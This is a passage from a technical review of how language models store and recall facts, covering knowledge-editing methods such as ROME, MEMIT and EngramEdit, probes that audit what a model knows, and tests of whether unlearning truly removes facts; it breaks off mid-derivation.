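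| Late lookup | Four transformers with 1.2 to 2.8 billion parameters; Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral | Swapped weights (Nief and colleagues); restored experts (Lu, Modarressi and colleagues) | Late components contribute in all of them; only the swapped weights show that they can supply a missing fact |

### Larger models

There is little evidence from models with more than 15 billion parameters, and most of it covers only one step of the account at a time. Elhelo and Geva's study of Llama 3.1 70B concerns attention heads. Biran and colleagues' results for Llama 3 70B are consistent with enrichment, but they show only that a fact could be read at the name, not that early MLPs had added it. The work on Qwen3-30B-A3B, Mixtral and GLM-4.5-Air extends the size range but doesn't test enrichment at the name.

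Behavioural studies cover much larger models. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) relates recall accuracy to a model's size and to how often a topic appears in training text. The relationship accounts for about 60% of the variation among 16 dense models and also holds across a wider set of 38, including closed ones. Larger models mainly gain facts about rarer topics. These gains could come from any internal mechanism, so they are little evidence of where recall happens.

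Venhoff and colleagues' behavioural tests bear a little more directly on the mechanism. Pixtral-Large, with 124 billion parameters, answered 56% of questions about objects it had correctly identified in a picture, compared with 68% for its text model when given the name. Reasoning in writing first raised Pixtral-Large's score by 15 points, to 71%, but raised the text model's by only four. One would expect this if the model recognised objects in pictures too late for an early lookup, and writing out the name gave it another chance.

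Outside researchers usually can't inspect or change the internal vectors of closed frontier models. As a partial exception, Anthropic traced refusals and two-step recall inside its commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. But that model is well behind the current frontier, and the experiments didn't compare attention with MLPs at the end of a name.

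## What the account supports in editing stored facts

Facts change, and retraining a large model to correct a few of them takes a lot of compute. The standard account suggests that finding the weights that hold an outdated fact and rewriting only those would take less. This approach, *locate-then-edit*, assumes that the fact has a location, that this location is the best place to change it, that the change will carry over to other wordings and to whatever follows from the new fact, and that the model's other facts will stay as they were.

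The alternative paths that Hochman and colleagues found make it doubtful that most facts are located in a single layer. Editing might still work, and Meng and colleagues developed their editing method partly as a test. If they could insert a fact by changing one MLP, and the model then used it like any other fact, this would support their hypothesis that such MLPs store facts.

### How ROME rewrites a fact

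To make GPT-2 XL answer that the Space Needle is in Paris, ROME (rank-one model editing) treats the output matrix $W$ of one MLP as a memory that maps a key to a value. The key here is the full list of the MLP's neuron activations, not the pattern of a single neuron.

ROME computes two vectors before it changes any weights. The first is the key for the Space Needle. To get it, ROME runs the model on 50 short random texts, each followed by the name, and averages the activations at the last subject token in the chosen layer. The second is the value $v_*$, which makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the MLP's output at that token. ROME finds $v_*$ by gradient descent, with a penalty for changing how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the model still describes the Space Needle as a tower.

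Finally, ROME changes $W$ so that it turns the key $k_*$ into $v_*$ while disturbing the other stored values as little as possible:

$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*} \qquad\qquad C = \sum_i k_i k_i^{\top}$$

The sum in $C$ runs over the keys that the layer already stores. Nobody has a list of these, so ROME estimates $C$ from a sample of Wikipedia text. The change to $W$ is a rank-one matrix, a column times a row. The column is the difference between the new value and the old one, and the row determines how strongly the change affects the output for each key.

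A layer with two-dimensional keys and values shows what $C$ does. Let the value $(1,0)$ stand for Seattle and $(0,1)$ for Paris. The layer stores two Seattle landmarks, the Space Needle with key $(1,0)$ and Pike Place Market with key $(1,1)$:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix} \qquad C = \begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix} \qquad C^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

Before the edit, $W$ turns both keys into $(1,0)$, Seattle. For the edit, the gap is $(0,1)-(1,0) = (-1,1)$, the row is $C^{-1}k_* = (1,-1)$ and the denominator is 1. This gives

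$$\hat W = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}-1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

The new matrix turns $(1,0)$ into $(0,1)$, so the Space Needle's stored location is now Paris. It still turns $(1,1)$ into $(1,0)$, so the market's stays Seattle. Without $C$, the row would have been $(1,0)$ and the market's location would have changed to Paris too.

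This protection fails when keys overlap too much. The edit would change the output for a third landmark with the key $(2,1)$ from $(2,0)$ to $(1,1)$, halfway between the two cities. Because this key is the sum of the other two, no linear update could change the Space Needle's output without also changing the output for at least one of the other two landmarks. A real layer has thousands of dimensions, but it may also store many more facts than that.

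In 7,500 CounterFact tests on GPT-2 XL, each inserting a single false fact, ROME made the new answer more probable than the true one in nearly every case, and for 96.4% of rephrased prompts. On prompts about similar subjects, the true answer remained more probable 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer also inserted every fact, but the true answer then remained more probable for only 40.4% of the similar subjects. Editing the knowledge neurons found by Dai and colleagues' method hardly worked. After ROME changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that Curie was known for inventing the first vaccine. The edit clearly affected sentences beyond the one it targeted, and the model generated details that the edit hadn't supplied.

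*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* introduced MEMIT, which inserts many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers, 3 to 8 in GPT-J (counted from 0). For a batch of new keys $K_1$, the change to a layer is $\Delta = RK_1^{\top}(C + K_1K_1^{\top})^{-1}$, where $R$ is the gap between the values that the layer should produce and those it produces now. MEMIT works upwards from the lowest layer and gives each layer an equal share of the gap that remains. AlphaEdit, from 2025, keeps MEMIT's search for values but removes the part of the weight change that would affect a sample of stored keys. In the example above, the change turns $(1,1)$ into zero, and AlphaEdit aims for this result with every key in the sample. If the keys pointed in every direction, only a change of zero would qualify. In practice the protection is approximate, as Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *Are We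 Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*

### Does tracing find the best layer?

Averaged over many facts, ROME's edits worked best at the last subject token in the middle layers of GPT-2 XL, where causal tracing also peaks. Meng and colleagues took this agreement as confirmation that they had found where facts are stored. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase and colleagues tested whether the agreement holds for individual facts. If it does, and tracing peaks at layer 5 for one fact and layer 17 for another, the best layer to edit should differ in the same way.

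They traced 652 facts in GPT-J (28 layers, counted from 1) and edited each one with ROME at nine different layers. Many facts had their strongest tracing effect outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and MEMIT edit. The score for an edit was the share of the possible gain in the new answer's probability:

$$\frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

In a regression on this score, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation, the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and both together explained 94.8%. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice for GPT-J, facts with a stronger tracing effect were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13).

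This is partly a ceiling effect. ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was very little variation left for tracing to predict, and the 94.7% may mostly reflect the poor results at layer 28. But Hase and colleagues also tried MEMIT, two kinds of fine-tuning and other tasks, such as erasing a fact instead of replacing it. Across these conditions, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variation on average, yet tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. It added the most when the task was to make the model give the true answer after noise had corrupted the subject, which is nearly the same setup as tracing itself.

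Tracing helped researchers choose the last subject token and the MLPs as targets for editing, but it doesn't identify which layer to edit for a particular fact.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit can work in a layer that doesn't seem to hold the fact because the edit overrides what other layers have added. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." In 2026, Hochman and colleagues offered another explanation, that an edit only has to change some necessary step in processing the name. If so, an edit should fail in a layer that the fact's path skips. They didn't test this with edits, and ROME's success at nearly every layer of GPT-J doesn't fit it well, unless nearly every layer is necessary there.

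ROME chooses $v_*$ by searching for a vector that makes the rest of the network produce the new answer, without looking for the old fact. This may be enough to explain why its edits succeed. The search should work in any layer whose output later layers still use. A successful edit would then provide little evidence about whether that layer held the old fact, which undermines editing as a test of where facts are stored.

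### Layer choice in other models

Masked diffusion models start with a blank answer and fill it in over several steps, and every position can attend to the words on both sides. Park and Jo, in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, moved a window of four layers through two such models and measured how well MEMIT worked in each window. In LLaDA, the ranking of windows by edit success closely matched the ranking by tracing effect, with a correlation of .98. In Dream, the correlation was only .33, because edits kept working in later layers where the tracing effect had faded.

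In Dream, two other localization methods, one based on gradients and one on knockout, each had a correlation of .98 with tracing, so a fault in tracing probably doesn't explain the result for that model. The high figure for LLaDA is consistent with the findings of Hase and colleagues, because Park and Jo averaged over facts before comparing layers, and tracing can be right on average without showing which layer to edit for a single fact. Tracing and editing can also favor different token positions. In DiffuGPT-m, a much smaller diffusion model, tracing pointed to the first token of the name, but edits succeeded 91% of the time at the last token and 62% at the first.

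Park and Jo therefore chose their layers by trying different ones. The best window was layers 1 to 4 in Llama 3 8B and 7 to 10 in Qwen2.5-7B (counted from 0). MEMIT, which edits MLPs, changed all 500 test facts in Qwen2.5-7B, so the case for editing attention instead in Qwen models can't be that MLP edits fail there.

The best layer to edit also depends on the editor's goals. *LSTMem* (2026) compares edits to three bands of layers in Qwen3.5-2B. Editing the middle band instead of the shallow one raised recall of the new fact by 6.3 points, and by 8.5 points for rephrased questions, but lowered retention of unrelated facts by 1.7 points. Editing the deep band improved recall slightly more but interfered much more with other facts. The middle band scores best only on a measure that combines these goals. *SCAN* (2026), which traces facts to smaller components in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-8B, found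 two peaks, one in the shallow layers and one in the middle-to-deep layers. Even the average fact may therefore not have one obvious place to edit.

### Rephrasings are the easy part

ROME scores 96.4% on rephrased prompts, but the test is fairly easy because CounterFact's rephrasings always keep the subject's exact name. Because of the causal mask, only text before a given name can change the key at its last token. "The Space Needle is in" and "The Space Needle can be found in" therefore produce the same key, and the edited layer adds the same new value in both. ROME accounts for variation in the preceding text by averaging the key over random texts placed before the name. A harder test would use a different name for the same entity. Sakata and colleagues found that models often fail to group such names together when they are very different, so an edit to "New York City" might not reach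 "the Big Apple".

An edit can depend closely on the conditions under which it was optimised. In LLaDA, Park and Jo found that MEMIT succeeded for 92% of facts with a one-token answer but only 27% of those with a four-token answer, compared with 98% and 89% in Llama 3 8B. MEMIT had optimised LLaDA's edits with the whole answer blank, but the model fills in a long answer gradually. Among four-token answers that LLaDA predicted correctly when all four tokens were blank, revealing the first token made at least one of the other predictions wrong 53% of the time. When the optimisation also included partly filled answers, success on four-token answers rose to 73%.

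### Consequences of a changed fact

If a model is edited to place the Space Needle in Paris, its answers about the Space Needle's country and Seattle's iconic landmark should change too. Researchers call such consequences *ripple effects*. ROME doesn't handle even the reverse of the edited fact. Meng and colleagues point out that "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" needs a separate edit. This is because the edited key belongs to the Space Needle, and a prompt about Seattle doesn't produce that key.

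Questions with several steps are harder still. For *COMPKE*, Cheng, Kan and colleagues (2025) built 11,924 questions that combine edited facts with other facts. One question asks where both *Christine* and *Pacific Heights* were filmed. An edit adds San Francisco and New York to the locations for *Christine*, previously only Los Angeles, so the right answer changes from Los Angeles to Los Angeles and San Francisco. Most of the editing methods they tested did only modestly well. MeLLo, which stores edited facts externally without changing the model's weights, got 39.5% right with GPT-4o mini but only 3.8% with Qwen2.5-3B.

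MeLLo's result shows that part of the difficulty is unrelated to where a fact is stored. The small model had the right fact in writing but couldn't use it to answer a complicated question. Cheng and colleagues report that methods that change weights tend to do better in small models, while methods that use an external store tend to do better in large ones.

Weight edits can also fail when a prompt refers to the subject indirectly, and the account of recall helps to explain why. Suppose an edit gives John Lennon a different spouse. The edited MLP adds the new fact when it receives the key for the last token of "John Lennon". The prompt "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" does not contain this name, and the model may identify Lennon only after the edited layer. If the upper layers have their own copy of the original fact, the model can still answer "Yoko Ono".

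The old answer could also return on one-step questions, because a model may have a second path to the fact or look it up at the last position. An edit optimised on one kind of prompt only has to outweigh the other routes on that kind of prompt. On a different kind, another route may contribute more and bring back the old answer. This explanation is plausible but untested. It could be tested by comparing how often edits fail to carry over to other prompts for facts with and without a second path.

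### Damage from many edits

The two-dimensional example suggests that edits will harm other facts as they accumulate. A single ROME edit does little visible harm, but when ROME's developers applied 10,000 edits one after another to GPT-J, accuracy on unrelated questions fell from 27.0% to 0.9%, and the model answered only 21.0% of the edited questions correctly. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* reports that MEMIT, which inserted the facts together, scored 26.6% on the unrelated questions and 96.7% on the edited ones.

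*KLOD* (Jeong, Kim and Kang, 2026) compares newer methods after 3,000 CounterFact edits. The table gives the percentage of edited facts the model got right, the percentage of unrelated predictions that stayed the same, and an average score on five general tests, including mathematics and translation.

| Method | Llama 3 8B: edited | Unrelated | General | Qwen2.5-7B: edited | Unrelated | General |
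|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 1 | 100 | 62 | 1 | 100 | 55 |
| ROME | 15 | 1 | 18 | 0 | 1 | 16 |
| AlphaEdit | 80 | 16 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| LocFT-BF | 100 | 2 | 42 | 100 | 8 | 50 |
| KLOD | 100 | 45 | 61 | 100 | 29 | 50 |

LocFT-BF and KLOD both fine-tune a single MLP matrix. KLOD, which Jeong and colleagues developed, stops raising the new answer's probability once it reaches 85% and penalises changes to the relative probabilities of all other words. These limits seem to protect unrelated facts much better than unrestricted fine-tuning does. In Llama 3 8B, both methods edit layer 22 of 32, far above the layers that tracing usually identifies.

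The comparison with ROME and AlphaEdit is less fair. The two fine-tuning methods go through all 3,000 edits several times in mixed batches, whereas ROME applies them one by one and AlphaEdit in batches of 100, so in those two methods a later edit can undo an earlier one. KLOD still changed more than half of the unrelated predictions in both models when the edits were CounterFact's false facts. When they were real answers to questions from zsRE, a question-answering dataset, KLOD preserved 86% of unrelated predictions in Llama 3 8B and 79% in Qwen2.5-7B.

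By contrast, *SCAN* reports near-perfect scores on both edited and unrelated facts after 1,000 sequential edits. These scores are reassuring only to the extent that the usual tests can detect damage from the edits.

### What the usual tests miss

Liu and colleagues argue that tests of whether an edit makes a model forget other facts mostly can't measure this. One common test compares the edited model's answers to unrelated questions with reference answers from a dataset. When they put 2,000 such questions from zsRE to an unedited Llama 3 8B, only about 33% of its answers agreed with the reference. An edit can't make the model lose a fact it never had, so most of these questions can't measure forgetting.

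The scoring adds another problem. Many tests feed the model the reference answer one token at a time and check whether it predicts each next token. A model that has just received "Massachusetts" will often predict "Institute of Technology", whatever the question was. Llama 3 8B got 40.6% of tokens right on questions it could answer and 37.6% on questions it couldn't, so the score hardly indicates whether a model knows the answer.

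Liu and colleagues then inserted 2,000 CounterFact facts with MEMIT and varied how strongly it protected existing knowledge by a factor of 10,000. The usual scores moved by only about 2.5 points, even with the unedited model included. They propose comparing the edited model with the unedited one, for example by checking whether the most likely next token after a question is still the same. This measure moved by 26 points.

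One kind of score can even improve while the other gets worse. After MEMIT made edits from zsRE, the token score on unrelated questions rose from 38.6% to 43.3%, which would suggest that editing had improved the model, but the most likely next token had changed for 54% of those questions. AlphaEdit had a slightly higher token score, 45.3%, but changed the most likely next token for 67% of the questions.

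The new measure probably exaggerates the damage. If an edited model starts its answer with a name where it used to start with "The", the next token changes but no fact has been lost. Something like this may have happened on zsRE, where exact matches with the reference answers rose from 0.2% to 5.1% after MEMIT's edits. The rise suggests that the model had learned to give short answers like those in the dataset. Liu and colleagues also judged the measures partly by how closely they followed the strength of MEMIT's protection. This test shows whether a measure detects change, but not whether the change is a loss of knowledge. The real damage to stored facts therefore probably lies somewhere between the two kinds of score.

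### Facts in a separate memory

Some newer models have a component that is closer to storage. DeepSeek's Engram design adds a large table of learned vectors to the transformer. At each position, the model looks up vectors for the short token sequences (*n-grams*) that end there, such as "Needle" and "Space Needle", and feeds them into the network. *EngramEdit* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that switching off this memory hurts performance on factual questions far more than reading comprehension, and therefore tries to edit facts by changing only the table.

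Their method begins like ROME, with a search for a change to the memory's output at the last subject token that makes the model give the new answer. But the lookup depends on exact word sequences, so "of Alex" and "about Alex" retrieve different vectors. The model therefore first writes several rephrasings of the fact, and the method finds one set of changes that works for all of them:

$$\min_U\; \lVert AU - B\rVert^2 + \sum_j \lambda_j \lVert u_j\rVert^2$$

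Each row of $A$ shows which n-grams appear in one wording, $B$ contains the required changes to the memory's output, and row $u_j$ of $U$ is the change to n-gram $j$. The penalty $\lambda_j$ is larger for short and common n-grams because they appear in many unrelated texts.

Cai and colleagues tested EngramEdit on LongCat-Flash-Lite, a mixture-of-experts model with such a memory. After 2,000 CounterFact edits, the edited model succeeded on 99.5% of the edited prompts and 97.0% of new rephrasings. Its score on unrelated prompts fell only from 86.8% to 85.2%. Fine-tuning just the vectors that the original prompt retrieves at the subject did equally well on unrelated prompts but reached only 59.1% on rephrasings. After 5,000 edits with EngramEdit, the model's average score on six general tasks was still above 96% of its original level.

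A design like this makes it nearly true by construction that an edit has a location, because the researchers know exactly which vectors they changed and can switch the changes off. Switching off the changes for one fact removed the new answer almost as completely as switching off every edit, while switching off an equal number of random changes made no difference.

A successful edit to the table doesn't show that the original fact was stored there. Weights elsewhere in the network may also hold the fact, and a change optimised for the right output can override them, just as ROME's can. A better test would be to delete the original vectors for "Space Needle" and check whether the model still answers "Seattle". The table also has an entry for each n-gram rather than each fact, so one entry can serve many facts and one fact can depend on many entries. About 2% of new rephrasings retrieved none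 of the vectors changed for their fact, and these accounted for half of the failures on rephrasings.

Looking facts up by their wording also limits how far an edit can spread. On multi-step questions, Cai and colleagues found that EngramEdit did about as well as ordinary fine-tuning when the model had to answer immediately. When the model could write out the steps, EngramEdit's accuracy was nearly three times that of the best alternative. This fits the problem with "John Lennon's spouse", because the model uses the edited vectors only once it has written the name.

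*Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* (2026) describes a memory that avoids this restriction by using the model's internal vectors for the lookup. For each fact measured, one part of the memory had a weight of 0.93 to 0.98, and the model used the same part again when the fact was the second step of a two-step question. Editing that part can therefore affect the answers to both one-step and two-step questions. The evidence comes from measurements, which don't rule out that other weights carry related information.

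## What the account supports in auditing stored knowledge

An audit tries to establish what a model's weights contain without changing them. Before relying on a model for facts about Beats Music, a user might want to know how much information the model holds about the company. In the standard account, this is a question about enrichment, or how much the layers have added to the vector at "Music". Whether the model holds the fact that Apple owns the company is a question about both enrichment and extraction, because a fact can be present in that vector and never reach the last position. A developer who has tried to remove the fact needs to know whether it is gone, which is a question about storage. This is much harder to answer because it covers every part of the weights that could produce the fact.

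### How much a model knows about an entity

Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, built a probe called KEEN that works before the model writes anything. The model reads "This document describes Napoleon", and they take the vectors at the last subject token from three neighbouring layers, about three quarters of the way up. After rescaling these vectors and averaging them into one vector $z$, they compute

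$$f(z) = \sigma(\theta \cdot z)$$

where the sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. They trained $\theta$ to predict the share of questions about an entity that the model answers correctly. The data covered 3,472 entities from PopQA with about five questions each, and the test used entities that were not in the training set.

In six models, from GPT-2 XL to Vicuna 13B, the predicted share correlated with the real one at 0.58 to 0.68. Wikipedia page views correlated with it at only 0.25 to 0.32, so the probe measures more than an entity's fame. But a correlation of 0.64 accounts for only about 41% of the variation between entities, and the predictions tend to be too high for entities the model knows little about and too low for those it knows well. The score also covers the entity as a whole. Gottesman and Geva point out that a score of 0.55 for Napoleon doesn't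 show whether the model can name the military academy he attended.

A version of the probe that uses vocabulary projections did equally well. Words such as "Senator", "Players" and "Movie" raise its score, while numbers and word fragments lower it. This fits the idea that enrichment fills the vector of a well-known entity with related words. But the probe could simply be detecting categories, such as politicians and football clubs, about which these models happen to store many facts. Comparing senators only with other senators would show how much of the correlation remains.

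The most useful result for auditing came from fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on Wikipedia paragraphs about one subject at a time. For those subjects, accuracy rose by 0.16 and the KEEN score by 0.18. The model got worse at questions about other entities, but their KEEN scores hardly changed. Gottesman and Geva selected 85 of these other entities, for which accuracy had fallen from 0.50 to 0.24 while the KEEN score went from 0.46 to 0.49. When they bypassed the later fine-tuned layers, accuracy returned almost to its original level. The facts were still available in the vectors, but the later layers were suppressing them. Because the 85 entities were chosen for their unchanged scores, this result shows that suppression happens but not how common it is.

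Newer probes score higher, but on an easier task. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) reports that a linear classifier can distinguish known from unknown cases before the model writes anything, with an AUROC of 0.953 in Llama 3.1 8B, 0.923 in Gemma 4 12B and 0.890 in Gemma 4 31B. A case counted as unknown if all eight attempts at an answer failed, and the comparison excluded the doubtful cases in between. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (2026) found that a linear classifier can predict whether an entity occurred in the training data, and that it works best just before the middle layers. Like the known-entity features in Gemma 2, this is a sign of familiarity, and a name can appear in the training data without the model learning the fact in question.

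### Facts a model holds but doesn't state

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. For a question $q$, they collect right answers $a$ and plausible wrong answers $\tilde a$, give each a score $S$, and calculate

$$K_q = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\tilde a)\in\Omega} \mathbb{1}\big[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde a)\big]$$

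where $\Omega$ is the set of all right–wrong pairs and $\mathbb{1}$ counts the pairs in which the right answer scores higher. An *external* score uses only the probabilities that the model gives to tokens, while an *internal* score can also use the vectors inside it. A model has *hidden knowledge* of a set of facts if an internal score gives a clearly higher average $K$ than every external score does.

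One question asks which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its number with a BMW engine. The table shows how Gemma 2 9B scores six answers.

| Answer | Right? | Probability of writing it | Probability of "True" when asked to check it | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
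| BMW engines | no | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| $K$ | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Two right and four wrong answers make eight pairs, and only the probe orders all of them correctly. But it scores "Volvo" just 0.015 above "BMW Group" and gives even "Volvo Buses" less than a 50% chance of being right. Neither affects $K$, which depends only on the order.

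Gekhman and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the right answer if it hadn't come up. Their internal score was a linear probe on the model's vector after the model had read the question and a proposed answer. The probe beat the best of three external scores for every model and relation. The average relative gap was 40%, ranging from 14% in Llama 3 8B to 57% in Gemma 2 9B. In 9% of the questions, the right answer never appeared among the 1,000 samples, yet the probe ranked it above every wrong one.

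These results concern recognition more than recall. Once the model has processed the name "Volvo Buses", it can also retrieve facts about that company, perhaps including that it built the B58. Some hidden knowledge may therefore be accessible only from the answer's name, which a question about the bus doesn't contain. The probe may also have partly learned to reject odd-looking answers, because the right answers in its training data were the model's own preferred outputs, while the wrong ones came from much more random sampling. But a preference for likely answers can't explain the 9%, because the model assigns those right answers very low probabilities.

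The definition also requires the probe to beat *every* external score, and nobody can test them all. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) show why this matters in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, although they studied logical conclusions rather than facts. Qwen3-0.6B answered "YES" to all 1,200 questions about whether a conclusion follows, when half the answers should have been "NO". A probe separated the two halves with an AUROC of 0.96, but the difference between the model's own scores for "YES" and "NO" reached an AUROC of 0.89. This difference mostly ranked the questions correctly but always favored "YES", and moving the cutoff raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. In the 8-billion-parameter version, the probe's advantage over the score difference was only 0.008.

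*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) also reports modest gains from adding internal vectors to the information in the output. On multiple-choice questions, this raised the AUROC for detecting errors by 0.029 in a Qwen model and 0.060 in a Llama model. On a second task, where detection from the output alone was already close to perfect, the gains were below 0.005.

A different approach needs no access to the model's vectors, so it also works on closed models. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, call a fact *encoded* if the model can usually reproduce it after reading the text that precedes it on Wikipedia. They call it *known* if the model usually answers each of four questions about it correctly, two of them in the reverse direction. GPT-5 and Gemini 3, frontier models at the time, had encoded 95 to 98% of 2,150 facts, but without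 reasoning first, they failed to recall 25 to 33% of the facts. With reasoning, models recalled 40 to 65% of the encoded facts they couldn't recall directly.

A single failed reverse question is enough to fail the test for "known". The test for "encoded" is lenient because about 100 words of context can help a model guess, although Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude guessable facts. They suggest that much hidden knowledge may consist of facts that a model can state in the right context. Consistent with this, the models did no worse on reverse questions than on direct ones when given several answers to choose from. So for an auditor, one failed question is weak evidence that a fact is missing.

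### What the probe may have learned by itself

When a linear probe's vectors have more dimensions than there are labeled examples, it can nearly always fit the labels exactly. With 4,096-dimensional vectors and 1,000 labeled entities, for example, it can fit even labels assigned by coin toss. Only the probe's accuracy on new examples is informative, and that accuracy has to be compared with a baseline.

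*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) turned the random-label control into a measure, in which each word has a fixed random label:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on random labels}$$

The same words occur in training and testing, so a probe that only memorises words does well on both the real task and the random-label task, and has low selectivity (the gap between the two accuracies). Selectivity is an imperfect measure because accuracy on random labels depends on the vectors as well as on the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that this accuracy dropped substantially when the vectors came from a model with random weights.

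Random labels are less helpful in an audit of facts about entities. If the test entities are all new, a probe trained on random labels will score at chance whether or not the real probe relies on a shortcut. For example, a nationality probe may label Pietro Mennea "Italian" because it learned from other athletes that such names tend to be Italian. In that case, the association between name and nationality is in the probe, and the model supplied only the spelling.

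To rule this out, the auditor needs a baseline predictor that uses the same clues but lacks the model's knowledge. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* includes several. Its classifier was at chance on vectors from layer 0, and predictions from question length or popularity alone reached at most 0.58 and 0.60, respectively. Gekhman and colleagues addressed a subtler leak, in which a probe trained on the fact that one person is married to another could learn the answer to the reverse question. They kept such pairs out of the test.

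A probe can also be compared with one that reads a different model's vectors. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison with Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, predicting whether a model would answer a question correctly from either its own vectors or those of another model that had read the same question. On the full test sets, the other model's vectors usually worked about as well. Much of what such probes detect is therefore the question's difficulty, which any model's vectors can reveal.

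The models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions. On the rest, a model's own vectors predicted its success about 5% better than the other model's vectors did. This advantage grew with depth, as one would expect if it came from recall. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the other model, because its probe learned from questions on which the two usually agree, and any signal about its own success gives the wrong prediction when they disagree. But selecting questions the same way produced no advantage in mathematics, so the selection probably doesn't explain the whole effect.

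### Removed or only blocked?

*Unlearning* means training a model further so that it loses chosen knowledge and keeps the rest. Ideally, the resulting model would be indistinguishable from one that had never seen the data. Many tests check only whether the model still gives the answer, so they can't distinguish a missing fact from a blocked one. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, recovered 88% of the accuracy models had before unlearning. They also warn that unlearning may look more robust than it is when researchers test it on facts the model learned in a separate fine-tuning phase instead of its original training.

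In the key–value picture of an MLP, a fact can survive unlearning if the method changes how strongly a neuron responds but leaves intact the value vector that the neuron adds. According to a 2024 study, *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, fine-tuning works this way, mainly in the final layers. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, read the value vectors through the output matrix and found traces of the knowledge after unlearning.

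Changes in a model's vectors support the same conclusion. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compares vectors for the same text before and after unlearning and finds them very similar in the first two thirds of the layers. *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (2026) gradually moves the weights from their original values to their unlearned ones. Along the way, models tend to stop reproducing the text word for word before they lose the knowledge in it. However, one fact may be only a small part of a vector, so two vectors can be very similar even if only one contains the fact.

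Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, devised a more direct test with three models. The original trained on all the data, the *retain model* trained without the facts in question, and the unlearned model is the original after unlearning. They feed the original a question with its answer and overwrite its vectors, at one layer $\ell$ and at the positions where it predicts the answer, with those from the retain model. The answer's log-probability falls by $\Delta_\ell^{\text{ret}}$. They then do the same with vectors from the unlearned model, which gives $\Delta_\ell^{\text{unl}}$. The score is

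$$\text{UDS} = \frac{\sum_\ell \Delta_\ell^{\text{ret}}\, r_\ell}{\sum_\ell \Delta_\ell^{\text{ret}}} \qquad\qquad r_\ell = \frac{\Delta_\ell^{\text{unl}}}{\Delta_\ell^{\text{ret}}}\ \text{(limited to between 0 and 1)}$$

The score leaves out layers with a $\Delta_\ell^{\text{ret}}$ of 0.05 or less. A score of 1 means the unlearned model's vectors do as much harm as those of a model that never learned the fact, and 0 means they do no harm.

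Lee and colleagues tested the score on Llama 3.2 1B with questions about invented authors. It separated models trained on these facts from models that weren't, with an AUROC of 0.971 and a best threshold of 0.77. They also compared eight unlearning methods, each with the settings that did best on the usual measures. Only two scored above 0.77.

Vocabulary projection, a simpler method than patching, can overstate how much knowledge has been erased. In one example, a model had learned to reply "I don't know" instead of naming the genre "historical fiction". Projection gave an erasure score of 0.801 and detected no trace of the answer in layers 7 to 13 (of 16, counted from 0). Patching gave a score of only 0.209, because the original model's upper layers could still turn the vectors from those layers into the answer. The depth of erasure also varied with the kind of question. In another model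 that had learned to say "I don't know", the score was 0.624 for yes-or-no questions and below 0.05 for questions answered with names, titles and other responses.

A low score is good evidence that a fact remains, but a high score is weaker evidence that it is gone. Lee and colleagues patch only the positions where the model predicts the answer. An unlearned model might still add the fact to the vector at the subject's name but fail to extract it. Its vectors at the tested positions would then lack the answer, just like the retain model's, and the score would be high even though the fact remained.

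Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, prove that output tests have a similar blind spot. Suppose that moving the final vector along some direction $v$ adds the same number $\lambda$ to the score $s_i$ of every word. The probabilities don't change, because

$$\frac{e^{s_i+\lambda}}{\sum_j e^{s_j+\lambda}} = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

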